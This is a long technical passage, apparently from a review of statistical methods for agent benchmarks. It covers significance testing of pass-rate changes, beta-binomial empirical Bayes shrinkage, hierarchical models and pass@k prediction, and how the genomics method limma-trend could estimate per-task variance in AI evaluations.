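Milletarì and Kundu applied the separate approach to a whole benchmark, Thinkingbox, which has 507 business tasks in five areas. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, used 20 independent trials per task. To compare the Qwen model before and after its additional training, Milletarì and Kundu calculated a plug-in interval for the change in pass rate on each task:

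difference ± 1.96 × √(r₁(1 − r₁)/m + r₂(1 − r₂)/m)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the pass rates before and after training. They counted a change as significant if the interval excluded zero.

| Area | Tasks | Pass rate rose | Pass rate fell | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 104 | 62 | 24 | 35 |
| Auto insurance | 100 | 58 | 28 | 32 |
| Consulting | 101 | 57 | 30 | 41 |
| Retail | 98 | 45 | 16 | 10 |
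| Banking support | 104 | 69 | 28 | 46 |

Twenty trials per model is a lot for agent testing, but it is only enough to detect large changes. When pass rates are near 50%, a difference must be about 30 percentage points to be significant. Most of the observed changes are therefore unresolved. In banking support, the pass rate changed on 97 tasks, but the interval excluded zero on only 46.

Plug-in intervals can also be too narrow in this kind of comparison. Suppose a model passes 20 out of 20 trials before training and 16 out of 20 afterwards. The perfect record adds nothing to the standard error, so the interval for the drop runs from about 2 to 38 points and excludes zero. But if four failures were spread at random over the 40 trials, all four would fall in the same set of 20 about 11% of the time, so the drop isn't significant by Fisher's exact test. Fisher's test tends to be too cautious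 in small samples, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, but the disagreement between the two methods shows how weak the evidence is.

Testing many tasks also produces false alarms. With a 5% error rate per task, 104 tests would produce about five even if training had changed nothing. The plug-in interval can produce somewhat more. If a task's success probability is 0.5 both before and after training, the interval excludes zero about 8% of the time, which would mean about eight false alarms in 104 tasks. Banking support had 46 significant changes, far more than eight, so most of them are probably real. The evidence is much weaker in retail, where chance could account for several of the ten significant changes.

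An evaluator can guard against false alarms by using a stricter significance threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 104 tasks, this raises the smallest significant difference from about 30 points to about 50 when pass rates are near the middle of the range. Very few real changes are that large, so the evaluator would miss many real regressions.

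Even a correct detection will often exaggerate the size of a change. If a task's true success probability falls 15 points, from 0.55 to 0.40, the change will usually count as significant only if the observed drop is about twice that large. An evaluator who takes the sizes of the significant regressions at face value will therefore overestimate many of them, although each task's estimate is unbiased before the selection.

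## The case for borrowing from other tasks' success rates

For a pass/fail task, the within-task variance is p_i(1 − p_i), so an evaluator can estimate it by estimating the success probability p_i. Three passes in three trials, taken alone, are consistent with a success probability anywhere between 29% and 100%. But the evaluator usually has results for many other tasks too. If few tasks in the benchmark have success probabilities near 50%, a perfect record probably means a high success probability, but if many do, more of the perfect records are due to luck.

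Borrowing also helps correct the exaggeration that comes from picking out striking results. The evaluator can estimate how much luck usually contributes to a perfect record and adjust for it, so choosing tasks by their results no longer biases the estimates. This works only if the evaluator assumes the right distribution of success probabilities across tasks and the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance would lead the evaluator to treat them differently. Whether one distribution can cover both easy and hard tasks is disputed.

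### The beta-binomial model

The usual model has a layer for differences between tasks and a layer for chance within each task. The first layer is a prior distribution for the success probabilities, normally a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The beta distribution has mean μ = a/(a + b). When a + b is large, most tasks' success probabilities lie close to μ, and when it is small, most lie near 0 or 1. The between-task variance τ² is μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1), and the average within-task variance is μ(1 − μ) − τ².

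The second layer is the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of c passes in m independent trials when the success probability is p_i. (Some researchers use the same combined formula for trials that are not independent.)

The evaluator then has to choose a and b. For a task picked at random, the chance of c passes is an average over every success probability the task might have:

P(c) = C(m, c) × B(a + c, b + m − c) / B(a, b)

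Here C(m, c) is the number of ways to choose c trials out of m, and B is the beta function, a standard integral that software can evaluate. Multiplying P(c) across all tasks gives the marginal likelihood, the probability of the whole set of results for a given a and b. The evaluator picks the a and b that make this probability largest. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because the prior is estimated from the data.

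Suppose an evaluator runs 160 tasks three times each. The system fails all three trials on 50 tasks, passes one on 30, passes two on 30 and passes all three on 50. The beta distribution that best fits these counts is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is U-shaped, with most tasks' success rates near 0 or 1. Under this prior, the chance of three passes is (0.5/1) × (1.5/2) × (2.5/3), or 31.25%, which matches the observed 50 tasks in 160. Under a uniform prior, the expected count would be 40 tasks for each of the four results, and the observed counts are about 150 times less likely than under Beta(0.5, 0.5).

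Fitting the prior requires at least two trials per task. With only one trial per task, the distribution of results depends only on the prior's mean, a/(a + b), so the results can't show whether the tasks' success rates are similar or very different.

The next step is to update the prior for each task. After c passes in m trials, the distribution of p_i becomes Beta(a + c, b + m − c), called the posterior. Its mean is (a + c)/(a + b + m), which is a weighted average of the task's own pass rate r and the prior mean:

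m/(m + a + b) × r + (a + b)/(m + a + b) × μ

A Beta(a, b) prior counts for as much as a + b extra trials. Beta(0.5, 0.5) counts as one trial, so after three real trials the task's own pass rate gets three-quarters of the weight in the estimate.

Finally, the evaluator needs the variance. The posterior mean of p(1 − p) is the mean of p minus the mean of p², which works out to

(a + c)(b + m − c) / ((a + b + m)(a + b + m + 1))

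Putting the adjusted success probability straight into p(1 − p) overestimates the variance, because it ignores the remaining uncertainty about p. After three passes, the adjusted probability is 0.875, which gives 0.875 × 0.125, or about 0.109. The formula that accounts for the uncertainty gives 0.0875.

### What borrowing changes with three trials

The table applies the formula to the 160 tasks and compares it with the unbiased estimate from each task's own trials.

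| Passes in 3 trials | Tasks | Variance estimate from the task alone | Adjusted success probability | Expected variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0875 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.0875 |

Both methods give the same average variance over tasks. The separate estimates average 60/160 × 0.333 = 0.125, and the shrunken ones average 100/160 × 0.0875 + 60/160 × 0.1875 = 0.125. Borrowing therefore doesn't change the error bar on the benchmark score here, only how the variance is divided among the tasks.

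Borrowing makes that division much more accurate if the success probabilities follow Beta(0.5, 0.5). In that case, with three trials, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.135 for the separate estimates and 0.074 for the shrunken ones. Giving every task the overall average of 0.125 has a typical error of 0.088, so even ignoring all differences between tasks is more accurate than using each task's own estimate.

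Shrinking improves the estimates on average across tasks, but it makes some of them worse. If the system always passes a task, the separate estimate is always 0, the correct value, while the shrunken estimate is always 0.0875. If the success probability is 0.5, the true variance is 0.25, but the shrunken estimate averages only about 0.16. Unlike the separate estimates, which are right on average for every task, the shrunken estimates are right on average only across the whole set.

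A single task's success rate also remains very uncertain. After three passes in three trials, the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 46% to almost 100%, which is hardly narrower than the 40% to 99.4% under a uniform prior. Borrowing would narrow it more if the tasks were more alike. The model still gives the refund company a usable single figure. If refunds were one of these 160 tasks and had passed all three trials, the chance that the next three would all pass would be about 72%.

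The same record of passes and failures can imply different variances on different benchmarks. In the speed test of computer-using agents, results varied on only two of the 50 tasks. A beta prior with the same mean and average variance as those results puts nearly every task's success rate close to 0 or 1. Under that prior, five passes out of five give an expected variance of about 0.002, compared with 0.065 under Beta(0.5, 0.5). For the two tasks with mixed results, the prior lowers the estimated variance from 0.2, when each task is estimated separately, to about 0.13.

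Borrowing makes each task's estimate depend on the rest of the benchmark, which people who prefer to judge each task separately would object to. But a prior fixed in advance is also a choice, and often a worse one. *Don't Pass@k* uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to scores with more than two possible values. For pass/fail tasks, the uniform version is Beta(1, 1). For the 160 tasks, this prior gives an average variance of 0.158, about a quarter too high, because it puts too much weight on middling success probabilities.

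Empirical Bayes treats the fitted a and b as if they were known exactly, which makes the results look too certain when there are few tasks. A fully Bayesian model gives a and b their own prior distributions. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates this approach for groups of questions and finds that it reduces the noise in groups with few questions. The fully Bayesian posterior has no simple formula, and fitting the model can take more computing than resampling the data.

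### Borrowing with the help of known features

The basic model pulls every task's estimated success rate toward the same mean. If the evaluator knows something about the tasks, such as their builders' difficulty ratings, a regression can use it to predict a different mean for each task, and the model then pulls each estimate toward that task's prediction.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It estimates the effects of language models, difficulty levels and tasks together, and moves noisy estimates toward the average for their type, which statisticians call partial pooling. They tested four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants in three difficulty levels. Most models made about ten attempts at each task, and two ran at several levels of reasoning effort, giving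 11,650 results in all.

Their regression adds up effects for the model, the difficulty level, the amount of reasoning and the individual task, and converts the sum into a predicted success probability, q. The actual success probability follows Beta(qφ, (1 − q)φ), where φ corresponds to a + b. If φ is 10 and there are ten trials, the adjusted estimate is halfway between the prediction and the observed pass rate. A larger φ means the regression predicts better, so its prediction gets more weight.

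On most GAIA tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues compared the beta-binomial regression with an ordinary binomial one that had the same predictors but no φ, so every success probability had to equal the value predicted for it. The beta-binomial version did better on WAIC, a score that estimates how well a statistical model would predict new data. This is good evidence that success probabilities vary by more than the predictors can explain, but it doesn't show that the estimate for any one task is accurate.

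*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), whose models are now part of the HiBayES software, compared this approach with three simpler ones, including the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. This stability is useful when trials are expensive, but some of it is an automatic result of shrinkage, because an estimate held close to a prior moves little when data are added or removed, even if the prior is wrong.

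The idea of shrinking toward a regression prediction is older. Statisticians have long used it to estimate figures for small areas from survey data. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, applied it to language models' accuracy on narrow topics. For a topic with observed accuracy Z, predicted accuracy f and sampling variance σ², their estimate is

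σ²/(σ² + A) × f + A/(σ² + A) × Z

A, the residual spread, measures how far true accuracies differ from the regression's predictions. Its estimate is the average of (Z − f)² − σ² over all topics, or zero if that average is negative, where Z is the observed accuracy, f is the prediction and σ² is the sampling variance. The prediction gets most of the weight when the sample is small, because σ² is then large, and the observed accuracy gets most of it when the regression predicts badly, because A is then large.

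To test the method, they drew small samples of questions from large datasets, estimated four models' accuracy on each topic, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. They repeated this 1,000 times. On multiple-choice datasets, the combined estimate's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than that of observed accuracy alone and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower than those from observed accuracy and mostly contained the true value at least 90% of the time, somewhat less than the intended 95%. On a set of text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, where most topics had plenty of questions, the combined estimate did worse, with a mean squared error of 0.0016 compared with 0.0010 for observed accuracy.

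The trials here were different questions on one topic, not repeats of one task, and the method needs a change before it can handle three repeats. If σ² is set to the usual plug-in value, r(1 − r)/m, it is zero when all three repeats pass, so the prediction gets no weight and the estimate stays at 100%. The beta-binomial model avoids this because it works from the counts of passes and failures.

### Tests against many recorded trials

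The best tests of borrowing use tasks that someone has already run many times. Researchers fit the model to a few of those trials and check its predictions against all of them. But in the main tests, they check predictions about a whole benchmark, not the variance of each task. They usually predict pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k trials, averaged over tasks. A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k trials succeed.

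*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) reports the broadest test, which used 104 pairings of a model with a benchmark, each with 80 recorded trials per task. Of these, 100 used competition mathematics benchmarks with 30 to 53 tasks, and four used a set of 3,600 graduate-level questions. The researchers drew between 5 and 80 trials per task, fitted a prior, and calculated pass^k and similar measures from it. The prior could be a mixture of up to four beta distributions, and they added distributions only if doing so improved the fit enough by a standard criterion (BIC).

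The better method depends on whether k is larger than the number of trials, m. If k is no larger than m, the evaluator can use the unbiased direct estimate, which counts the groups of k trials that contain only passes. If k is larger, there are too few trials to form a group of k, and the simple alternative is to raise each task's pass rate to the power k, which is biased. The table shows the average error for pass^k in percentage points.

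| Benchmarks | Direct, k ≤ m | Beta mixture, k ≤ m | Pass rate to the power k, k > m | Beta mixture, k > m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 30 tasks each | 1.03 | 1.85 | 7.07 | 3.51 |
| Mathematics, 30–53 tasks each | 1.10 | 2.34 | 9.46 | 4.97 |
| Graduate-level, 3,600 questions | 0.09 | 0.16 | 5.95 | 0.83 |

Borrowing cut the error by roughly half or more when the evaluator had to predict beyond the trials available. The typical pairing needed 15 trials per task with the mixture to come within 3 points at k = 60, and 35 with the simple alternative. When k was no larger than m, direct estimates were more accurate on all three sets. The test somewhat favors them because the 80-trial reference is a direct estimate that includes the trials being tested, so a direct estimate from all 80 trials has zero error by construction.

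This matters for the average within-task variance, which is the average of p minus the average of p², or pass^1 minus pass^2. With two or more trials per task, both quantities are in the range where direct estimation did best. Subtracting the direct estimate of pass^2 from that of pass^1 gives the average of the unbiased per-task variance estimates. An evaluator who wants only the average therefore has no obvious reason to borrow from other tasks.

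Borrowing also helps less when there are few tasks. On a benchmark of 30 mathematics problems with five trials each, the 95% intervals at k = 60 were 25 to 30 points wide on average. All 60 intervals (three measures for each of 20 models) contained the 80-trial reference. This is a weak check, because the intervals allow for the uncertainty of having only 30 tasks, while the reference used the same 30 tasks. With 3,600 questions, one pairing had intervals less than 3 points wide.

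In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predicted pass@k much further ahead, for k up to 1,000. They used small samples from 10,000 recorded attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from mathematics, programming and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that tests whether attackers can get past a model's safeguards. The beta-binomial predictions were the closest to the recorded results across models and datasets. The most common older method, which extends a straight line on logarithmic axes, sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%.

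In those tests, Kazdan and colleagues also gave more attempts to harder problems, so the improvement doesn't come from borrowing alone. A simulation separates the two effects by giving each of 64 problems four attempts, with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The beta-binomial prediction of pass@1000 had a typical error of 0.4 points, compared with 17 points for an earlier method that sorts the observed pass rates into bins before fitting a beta distribution. However, the simulation was an easy case for the beta-binomial model because an even spread is itself a beta distribution.

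In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2026) used empirical-Bayes priors to estimate pass@k on three programming benchmarks. They found that the best kind of prior depends on how well the system performs. Adding a separate group to the prior for tasks the system never passes was particularly informative when many tasks had success probabilities close to zero.

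A method can predict pass@k well and still estimate variance poorly. Systems with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99 on a task are both practically certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 trials, but their variances are 0.25 and about 0.01. For large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the tasks the system hardly ever passes, and pass^k on those it hardly ever fails. The 80-trial records that Tironi and colleagues used could be used to test variance estimates directly, by estimating each task's variance from three trials and comparing it with the variance over the other 77.

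### What the shape of the prior decides

A beta distribution can peak in the middle, lean to one side or pile up at both ends, but it can't give a sizable share of tasks a success probability of exactly zero. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half the problems had a success probability of 0.3 and the other half were impossible. With the same number of attempts at every problem, their method overestimated pass@1000 because it couldn't distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones. They also note that if the true success probabilities don't follow a beta distribution, the estimate may not converge to the correct pass@k even with unlimited trials.

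A badly chosen prior does more harm to unusual tasks. Suppose the fitted prior is Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 0.9 and counts as ten trials. A task that the system fails in all ten trials would then get an adjusted success probability of 0.45. The evaluator should notice the mismatch, since under this prior ten failures in a row would happen on about one task in 90,000. But with two or three trials per task, it can easily go unnoticed.

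Few trials make the prior's shape hard to check. Tironi and colleagues point out that with m trials per task, the distribution of the counts depends on the prior only through the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^m, where p is a task's success probability. On the 3,600 graduate-level questions, a single beta distribution was always enough with five trials per task, but from 35 trials onward, three-quarters of the fits needed two or more. The success probabilities had the same distribution throughout, but five trials were too few to show its shape.

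The average within-task variance depends only on the averages of p and p², so two trials per task are enough to estimate it without assuming a shape for the distribution of p. Dividing that variance among tasks takes more information. For example, the expected variance of the tasks passed twice also depends on the averages of p³ and p⁴, which can't be estimated from two trials per task alone. If p is assumed to follow a beta distribution, they can be calculated from the averages of p and p².

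The earlier example of 200 tasks with two trials each shows how much this can matter. Two very different systems would typically produce the same counts, and the best-fitting beta distribution, Beta(1/3, 1/3), reproduces them too.

| Success probabilities | Average variance, tasks whose trials agreed | Average variance, tasks whose trials disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tasks at 0.89, half at 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
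| 60 tasks at 1, 60 at 0, 80 at 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Fitted beta distribution | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The fitted values are a compromise between the two systems, and nothing in the 400 results shows which system produced them. A third trial per task wouldn't help, because both systems would still have the same expected counts. With four trials per task, the first system would pass exactly two on about 12 of the 200 tasks, and the second on about 30.

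## The case for pulling variances toward a shared trend

The beta-binomial model works only for pass/fail scores. With partial credit, the average score doesn't determine the spread, so an evaluator has to estimate the variance directly. The fourth approach moves each task's sample variance toward the variance of similar tasks without changing its average score.

Biologists developed this approach to study genes. A typical experiment measures the activity of thousands of genes in a handful of samples to find which genes differ between, for example, treated and untreated cells. Ling, Hong and Ignatiadis (2025) explain in *Empirical partially Bayes two sample testing* that ethical limits on animal studies and the exploratory nature of early experiments often keep the number of samples in single digits. So few samples give only a rough estimate of each gene's variance, as three trials do for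 a task, but researchers can also use data from the thousands of other genes.

### From a single target to a curve

Smyth (2004), in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, turned an earlier statistical model into a practical method, which is now part of a software package called limma. According to Ling and colleagues, the two main papers on limma have more than 50,000 citations between them. The method replaces each gene's sample variance, s², with a weighted average:

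moderated variance = (d × s² + d₀ × s₀²) / (d + d₀)

Here d is the sample variance's degrees of freedom, equal to m − 1 for m repeated measurements of one quantity. The method pulls the sample variance toward the shared target s₀², and the prior weight d₀ determines how strongly.

limma learns both s₀² and d₀ from all the genes together. For normally distributed data with d = 2, chance alone gives the logarithms of the sample variances a variance of about 1.64. Any excess comes from real differences between genes. If the logarithms had a variance of 2.29, the excess would be 0.65, which corresponds to a prior weight of 4. A smaller excess gives a larger weight, and with no excess at all every gene gets the same variance.

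A single target is a poor choice if the variance depends on something the researcher can see. In many experiments, for example, the variance changes steadily with a gene's average activity. In 2014, Law, Chen and colleagues described a refinement called limma-trend in *voom*, a paper on gene-sequencing data. It has three steps:

1. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the logarithm of the sample variance from a feature of the gene.
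2. Measure how widely the sample variances scatter around the curve, subtract the scatter that chance would produce, and convert the remainder (the residual spread) into a prior weight d₀.
3. Apply limma's formula to each gene, with the curve's value for that gene in place of the shared target.

A curve fitted through the logarithms underestimates the variance, because the logarithm of a noisy estimate is on average below the logarithm of the true value. If the variance depended only on the feature and each gene had 2 degrees of freedom, the curve would give about 56% of the true variance. limma corrects for this with a constant factor. Below, "trend value" means the corrected value.

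Suppose three measurements of a gene have a sample variance of 0.04, the trend value is 0.10 and the prior weight is 4. The moderated variance is

(2 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.10) / (2 + 4) = 0.08

with 6 degrees of freedom instead of 2. The extra degrees of freedom matter as much as the new estimate. A 95% interval for the gene's mean extends 4.30 standard errors either side with 2 degrees of freedom and only 2.45 with 6. So although the estimated variance doubles, the interval narrows from ±0.50 to ±0.40.

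Smyth designed the moderated variance for testing differences, and it is too low on average as an estimate of the variance. The distribution that limma assumes for the true variances has a long upper tail. Under it, this gene's expected variance is 0.12, obtained by dividing by d + d₀ − 2 instead of d + d₀. With these degrees of freedom, the moderated variances of many genes would average only two-thirds of the true average. An evaluator who wants an error bar for a whole benchmark should therefore average the original sample variances.

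### Why the trend can't replace the measurements

If a curve predicts the variance well, one option is to use the predicted value and ignore the gene's own sample variance, as MAP, a method for protein data, does. *How does limma-trend work?* (Nandy, Ling and Ignatiadis, 2026) compares MAP with limma-trend in simulations with 10,000 units (genes or proteins), of which 9,000 had no real difference between two groups. Every method was set to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported differences that are not real, at 5%.

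Each cell of the table gives the false discovery rate, followed by the share of real differences that the method found.

| Simulated data | Ordinary t-test | limma | limma-trend | Trend treated as exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trend, large residual spread | 4.6%, 12.9% | 5.8%, 33.5% | 5.8%, 33.0% | 50.2%, 53.5% |
| Trend, large residual spread | 4.6%, 12.9% | 5.4%, 31.7% | 5.8%, 32.0% | 51.3%, 52.5% |
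| Trend, moderate residual spread | 4.5%, 46.3% | 4.5%, 47.2% | 4.0%, 51.2% | 32.5%, 62.6% |
| Trend, no residual spread | 4.3%, 38.2% | 5.0%, 43.2% | 4.3%, 59.2% | 4.4%, 59.3% |

Treating the trend as exact was safe only when it was exact, and even then limma-trend did practically as well. In the other three cases, a third to a half of the reported differences were false. The false differences come from units that vary more than the trend predicts. If a unit's true variance is four times its trend value, its true standard error is twice the assumed one. A difference that should arise by chance once in a thousand tests then arises once in ten, so a search through thousands of units can report many false differences.

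The ordinary t-test has a milder version of the same problem. Its false alarm rate is correct over all units, but it disproportionately flags units whose few measurements happened to lie close together. limma-trend avoids this by calculating the chance of a false alarm among units with the same sample variance and value of the feature. Nandy and colleagues call the method "partially Bayes" because it assumes a prior distribution for the variances but none for the differences under test, so it does not pull an unusual gene's mean toward those of other genes.

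Most of the gain in the second row came from shrinkage alone, since limma with a single target did almost as well as limma-trend. The trend contributed much more when the residual spread was small. limma-trend's false discovery rate slightly exceeded 5% in the first two rows because half the units had ten times the variance of the other half, which doesn't match the smooth distribution that limma assumes. Nandy and colleagues propose a version that learns the distribution's shape from the data, and its false discovery rate stayed between 4.2% and 4.6% in all four cases. They also prove that, with enough units, this version controls the false discovery rate even if the fitted curve is wrong, though a bad curve makes it find fewer real differences.

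### What makes a feature safe to use

By default, limma-trend predicts a gene's variance from the average of the same measurements. This is legitimate for normally distributed data, though it looks circular, because the average and the sample variance are independent. If a gene's measurements happen to lie close together, that does not make its average more likely to be high or low.

The feature must also be independent of chance errors in the difference under test. Nandy and colleagues give a condition for this that researchers can check before the analysis, and most standard designs meet it. MAnorm2, a package for another kind of sequencing data, can violate it. When one group has two samples and the other has ten, the average of all twelve is independent of the difference between the group means. But MAnorm2 uses the midpoint of the two group means, so the two samples count as much as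 the ten. If the small group comes out high by chance, the feature and the difference both rise. In the simulation with two and ten samples, the variance fell steeply as the average rose, so these units also received a predicted variance that was too low. MAnorm2's false discovery rate was 12.6%, compared with 4.0% for limma-trend.

A feature from outside the measurements avoids the problem. In a study of 8,633 proteins, Nandy and colleagues used the number of peptides (protein fragments) identified for each protein. Proteins with few peptides had noisier measurements, and the methods without a trend reported a disproportionate share of their differences in these proteins. In one of the six comparisons, the t-test reported 322 differences, limma 503 and limma-trend 570. These counts can't show which method was right, because nobody knows which proteins really differed.

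Variances also differed more among the proteins with few peptides, so one curve with one residual spread didn't describe all the proteins. Nandy and colleagues therefore also grouped the proteins by peptide count and estimated a separate distribution of variances for each group. Long AI tasks could likewise need a separate distribution if their variances differ more from one another than those of short tasks do.

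### Unusual units

Pulling variances toward even a well-chosen trend can underestimate the variance of a unit that really is more variable than the rest. Zhou, Lindsay and Robinson (2014), in *Robustly detecting differential expression in RNA sequencing data using observation weights*, randomly split samples from ten people into two groups of five, so almost no gene should have differed between the groups. edgeR, a program that pulls each gene's variability toward a trend, still reported differences in a few genes that had one or two extreme measurements. Zhou and colleagues attribute these differences both to the influence of the extreme values on the group averages and to the pull toward the trend, which made those genes look less variable than they were.

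The program DESeq used the larger of the trend value and the gene's own estimate, and the same extreme values hardly affected it. The table applies each rule to three units, each with 2 degrees of freedom and a trend value of 0.10. For limma-trend, the prior weight is 4.

| Sample variance | Trend treated as exact | limma-trend | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
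| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Taking the larger value helps avoid overrating reliability on one important task. But it is a bad way to estimate the average, because it never corrects a high estimate downward.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy gives less weight to extreme measurements, which makes sense if a contaminated sample caused them. But if an agent normally scores 0.8 and sometimes crashes and scores zero, the crashes are part of its unreliability, and giving them less weight would remove variation that the evaluator wants to measure.

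### Pass/fail scores and the circular trend

No published AI evaluation appears to have used limma-trend or a similar method to estimate how much results vary on each task. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses one of the closest methods. It shares information from a few pilot trials across pass/fail tasks, but it does so with a common prior on their success probabilities, as in the beta-binomial model, rather than a trend in their variances.

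For pass/fail scores, a good reason not to copy limma-trend's default is that a task's average score and number of trials determine its sample variance exactly. The variance is r(1 − r) × m/(m − 1), where r is the pass rate, which is also the average score, and m is the number of trials.

If an evaluator plots the variances against the pass rates, every task will fall exactly on one curve. That curve is just the formula for the variance, so it would appear whatever the system's true success probabilities were. Pulling a task's estimate toward the curve changes nothing, because the curve's value for each task is the task's own sample variance. For example, if the system passes a task in every trial, the task's own estimate and the curve's value are both zero.

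The calculation also makes the estimates look far more certain than they are. Because every task lies on the curve, limma-trend would find no residual spread and give the curve unlimited weight. This problem doesn't arise with genes because a gene's mean doesn't fully determine its variance. In edgeR's model for gene-sequencing counts, a gene with mean count μ has variance μ + φμ², and the dispersion φ can differ between two genes with the same mean. The variance of a single pass/fail trial depends only on its success probability, so a trend has nothing left to predict once that probability is known.

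A more practical difficulty is that a variance of zero has no logarithm. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) includes eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and solved 10 in every run, so 93 tasks have a sample variance of zero. Adding a small constant before taking logarithms would let the software run, but the fitted curve would depend heavily on the choice of constant, because the natural logarithm of 0.001 is about −7 and that of 0.000001 is about −14.

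### Using a feature from outside the trials

Pass/fail tasks can still have a useful trend if the feature comes from outside the trial results, such as the time a person needs for the task or the difficulty rating its builders gave it. The evaluator could use the feature to predict the success probability, as in the regression models for borrowing, and calculate the variance from that probability. But the variance will be wrong if tasks with the same feature value have different success probabilities and the calculation ignores those differences.

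Suppose that, as in the half-and-half example, half of the tasks that take a person about an hour have a success probability of 0.1 and the other half have 0.9. A curve fitted to the success rate predicts 0.5 for all of them, which overstates the variance nearly threefold. A beta-binomial regression can account for the spread in success probabilities if the distribution it assumes fits. A curve fitted directly to the unbiased sample variances, without logarithms, gets the average variance right without assuming a distribution. With two trials per task, this amounts to using task length to predict how often the two trials disagree, then halving that rate.

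The evaluator then has to decide how far to pull each task's variance toward the curve. limma's weights assume normally distributed scores, so they don't apply. In the example of 160 tasks with three trials each, a suitable weight would move each task's variance estimate 70% of the way to the average of 0.125. This gives exactly the beta-binomial estimates, so shrinking the variances is the same calculation here as shrinking the success probabilities.

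But the 70% came from the assumed beta distribution. To estimate the weight without assuming the distribution's shape, the evaluator needs at least four independent trials per task. The evaluator can split these into two pairs and estimate the task's variance separately from each. If tasks whose first pair disagreed are also more likely to disagree in the second pair, some tasks really are more variable than others. The covariance between the two sets of estimates across tasks equals the variance of the true within-task variances.

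This test can distinguish the two systems that gave identical expected counts in the 200-task example. When every task has a success probability of 0.89 or 0.11, all the within-task variances are equal and the covariance averages zero. When 80 tasks are at 0.5 and the rest are certain passes or failures, the covariance averages 0.015. Each task's variance estimate should therefore be pulled all the way to the shared trend in the first case, but should largely keep its own value in the second.

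### Scores with partial credit

Continuous scores are closer to the data that limma was built for. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* provides the best evidence that such scores could support a trend. It tested agents on four tasks that required them to find and operate specialist scientific software. The researchers varied the information the agent received, its use of reasoning, the instructions to check its work, the time limit and the underlying model. They ran each of the resulting 432 configurations five times per task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

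On the three tasks where the specialist software was better than the language model alone, configurations with higher average scores varied less from run to run. Among runs that met a basic requirement, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeats of the same configuration. The amount of noise also depended strongly on the task, which a curve based on the average score alone would not capture. The average standard deviation between repeats was 85% of the distance between a trivial score and the specialist software's score for estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, but 11% for classifying DNA sequences.

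Some of the link between high scores and low variance could be an artifact, because one bad run changes both the average and the variance. Suppose every configuration has a 90% chance of scoring 0.8 on each run and a 10% chance of scoring zero. About 59% of configurations will score 0.8 in all five runs, with a sample variance of zero. Another 33% will have one failed run, which lowers the average to 0.64 and raises the sample variance to 0.128. A plot would show that higher-scoring configurations vary less, even though all have the same true variance. Any score with occasional severe failures has this problem, which is a weaker form of the circularity in pass/fail scores.

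The evaluator can avoid this problem by predicting the variance from something known before the runs. In this study, the information given to the agent is a good candidate. On the redshift task, every completed run that had the full recipe matched the specialist software's score, whatever the time limit, so the variance was close to zero. Without extra information, about nine in ten completed runs didn't reach the threshold. But the researchers didn't use such features to adjust their variance estimates, and four tasks are too few to show how variance changes across a benchmark of hundreds.

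### When scores aren't normally distributed

limma's formula for combining the two estimates relies on the normal distribution to say how noisy a sample variance is. Extreme values make it noisier. If a distribution has excess kurtosis κ (a measure of how heavy its tails are, which is zero for the normal distribution), the relative error of a sample variance from m trials is

√(2/(m − 1) + κ/m)

Human completion times suggest how large κ might be. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures task length by how long people take and has published many of the individual times. In an informal, apparently unreviewed reanalysis, the logarithms of these times had an excess kurtosis of about 8 around each task's typical value. With three trials per task, that would raise the relative error of each task's estimated variance from 100% to about 190%, and limma would give these estimates too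 much weight.

Heavy tails in data combined from many tasks don't prove that the times for any one task have heavy tails, because combining normal distributions with different variances also produces them. Under limma's assumptions, the combined data follow a Student t-distribution, which fit best of the three distributions in the reanalysis. The logarithms were also skewed toward long times. This is stronger evidence against limma's model, because combining normal distributions with the same center produces no skew, however much their variances differ. These are human times, and AI scores may behave differently.

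The accuracy of the human times also matters if evaluators use task length as the feature. Some tasks have only an estimated time, and by the same informal account, about 60% of such estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time. Errors of that size flatten the fitted curve and increase the residual spread, so limma-trend would correctly give the curve less weight.

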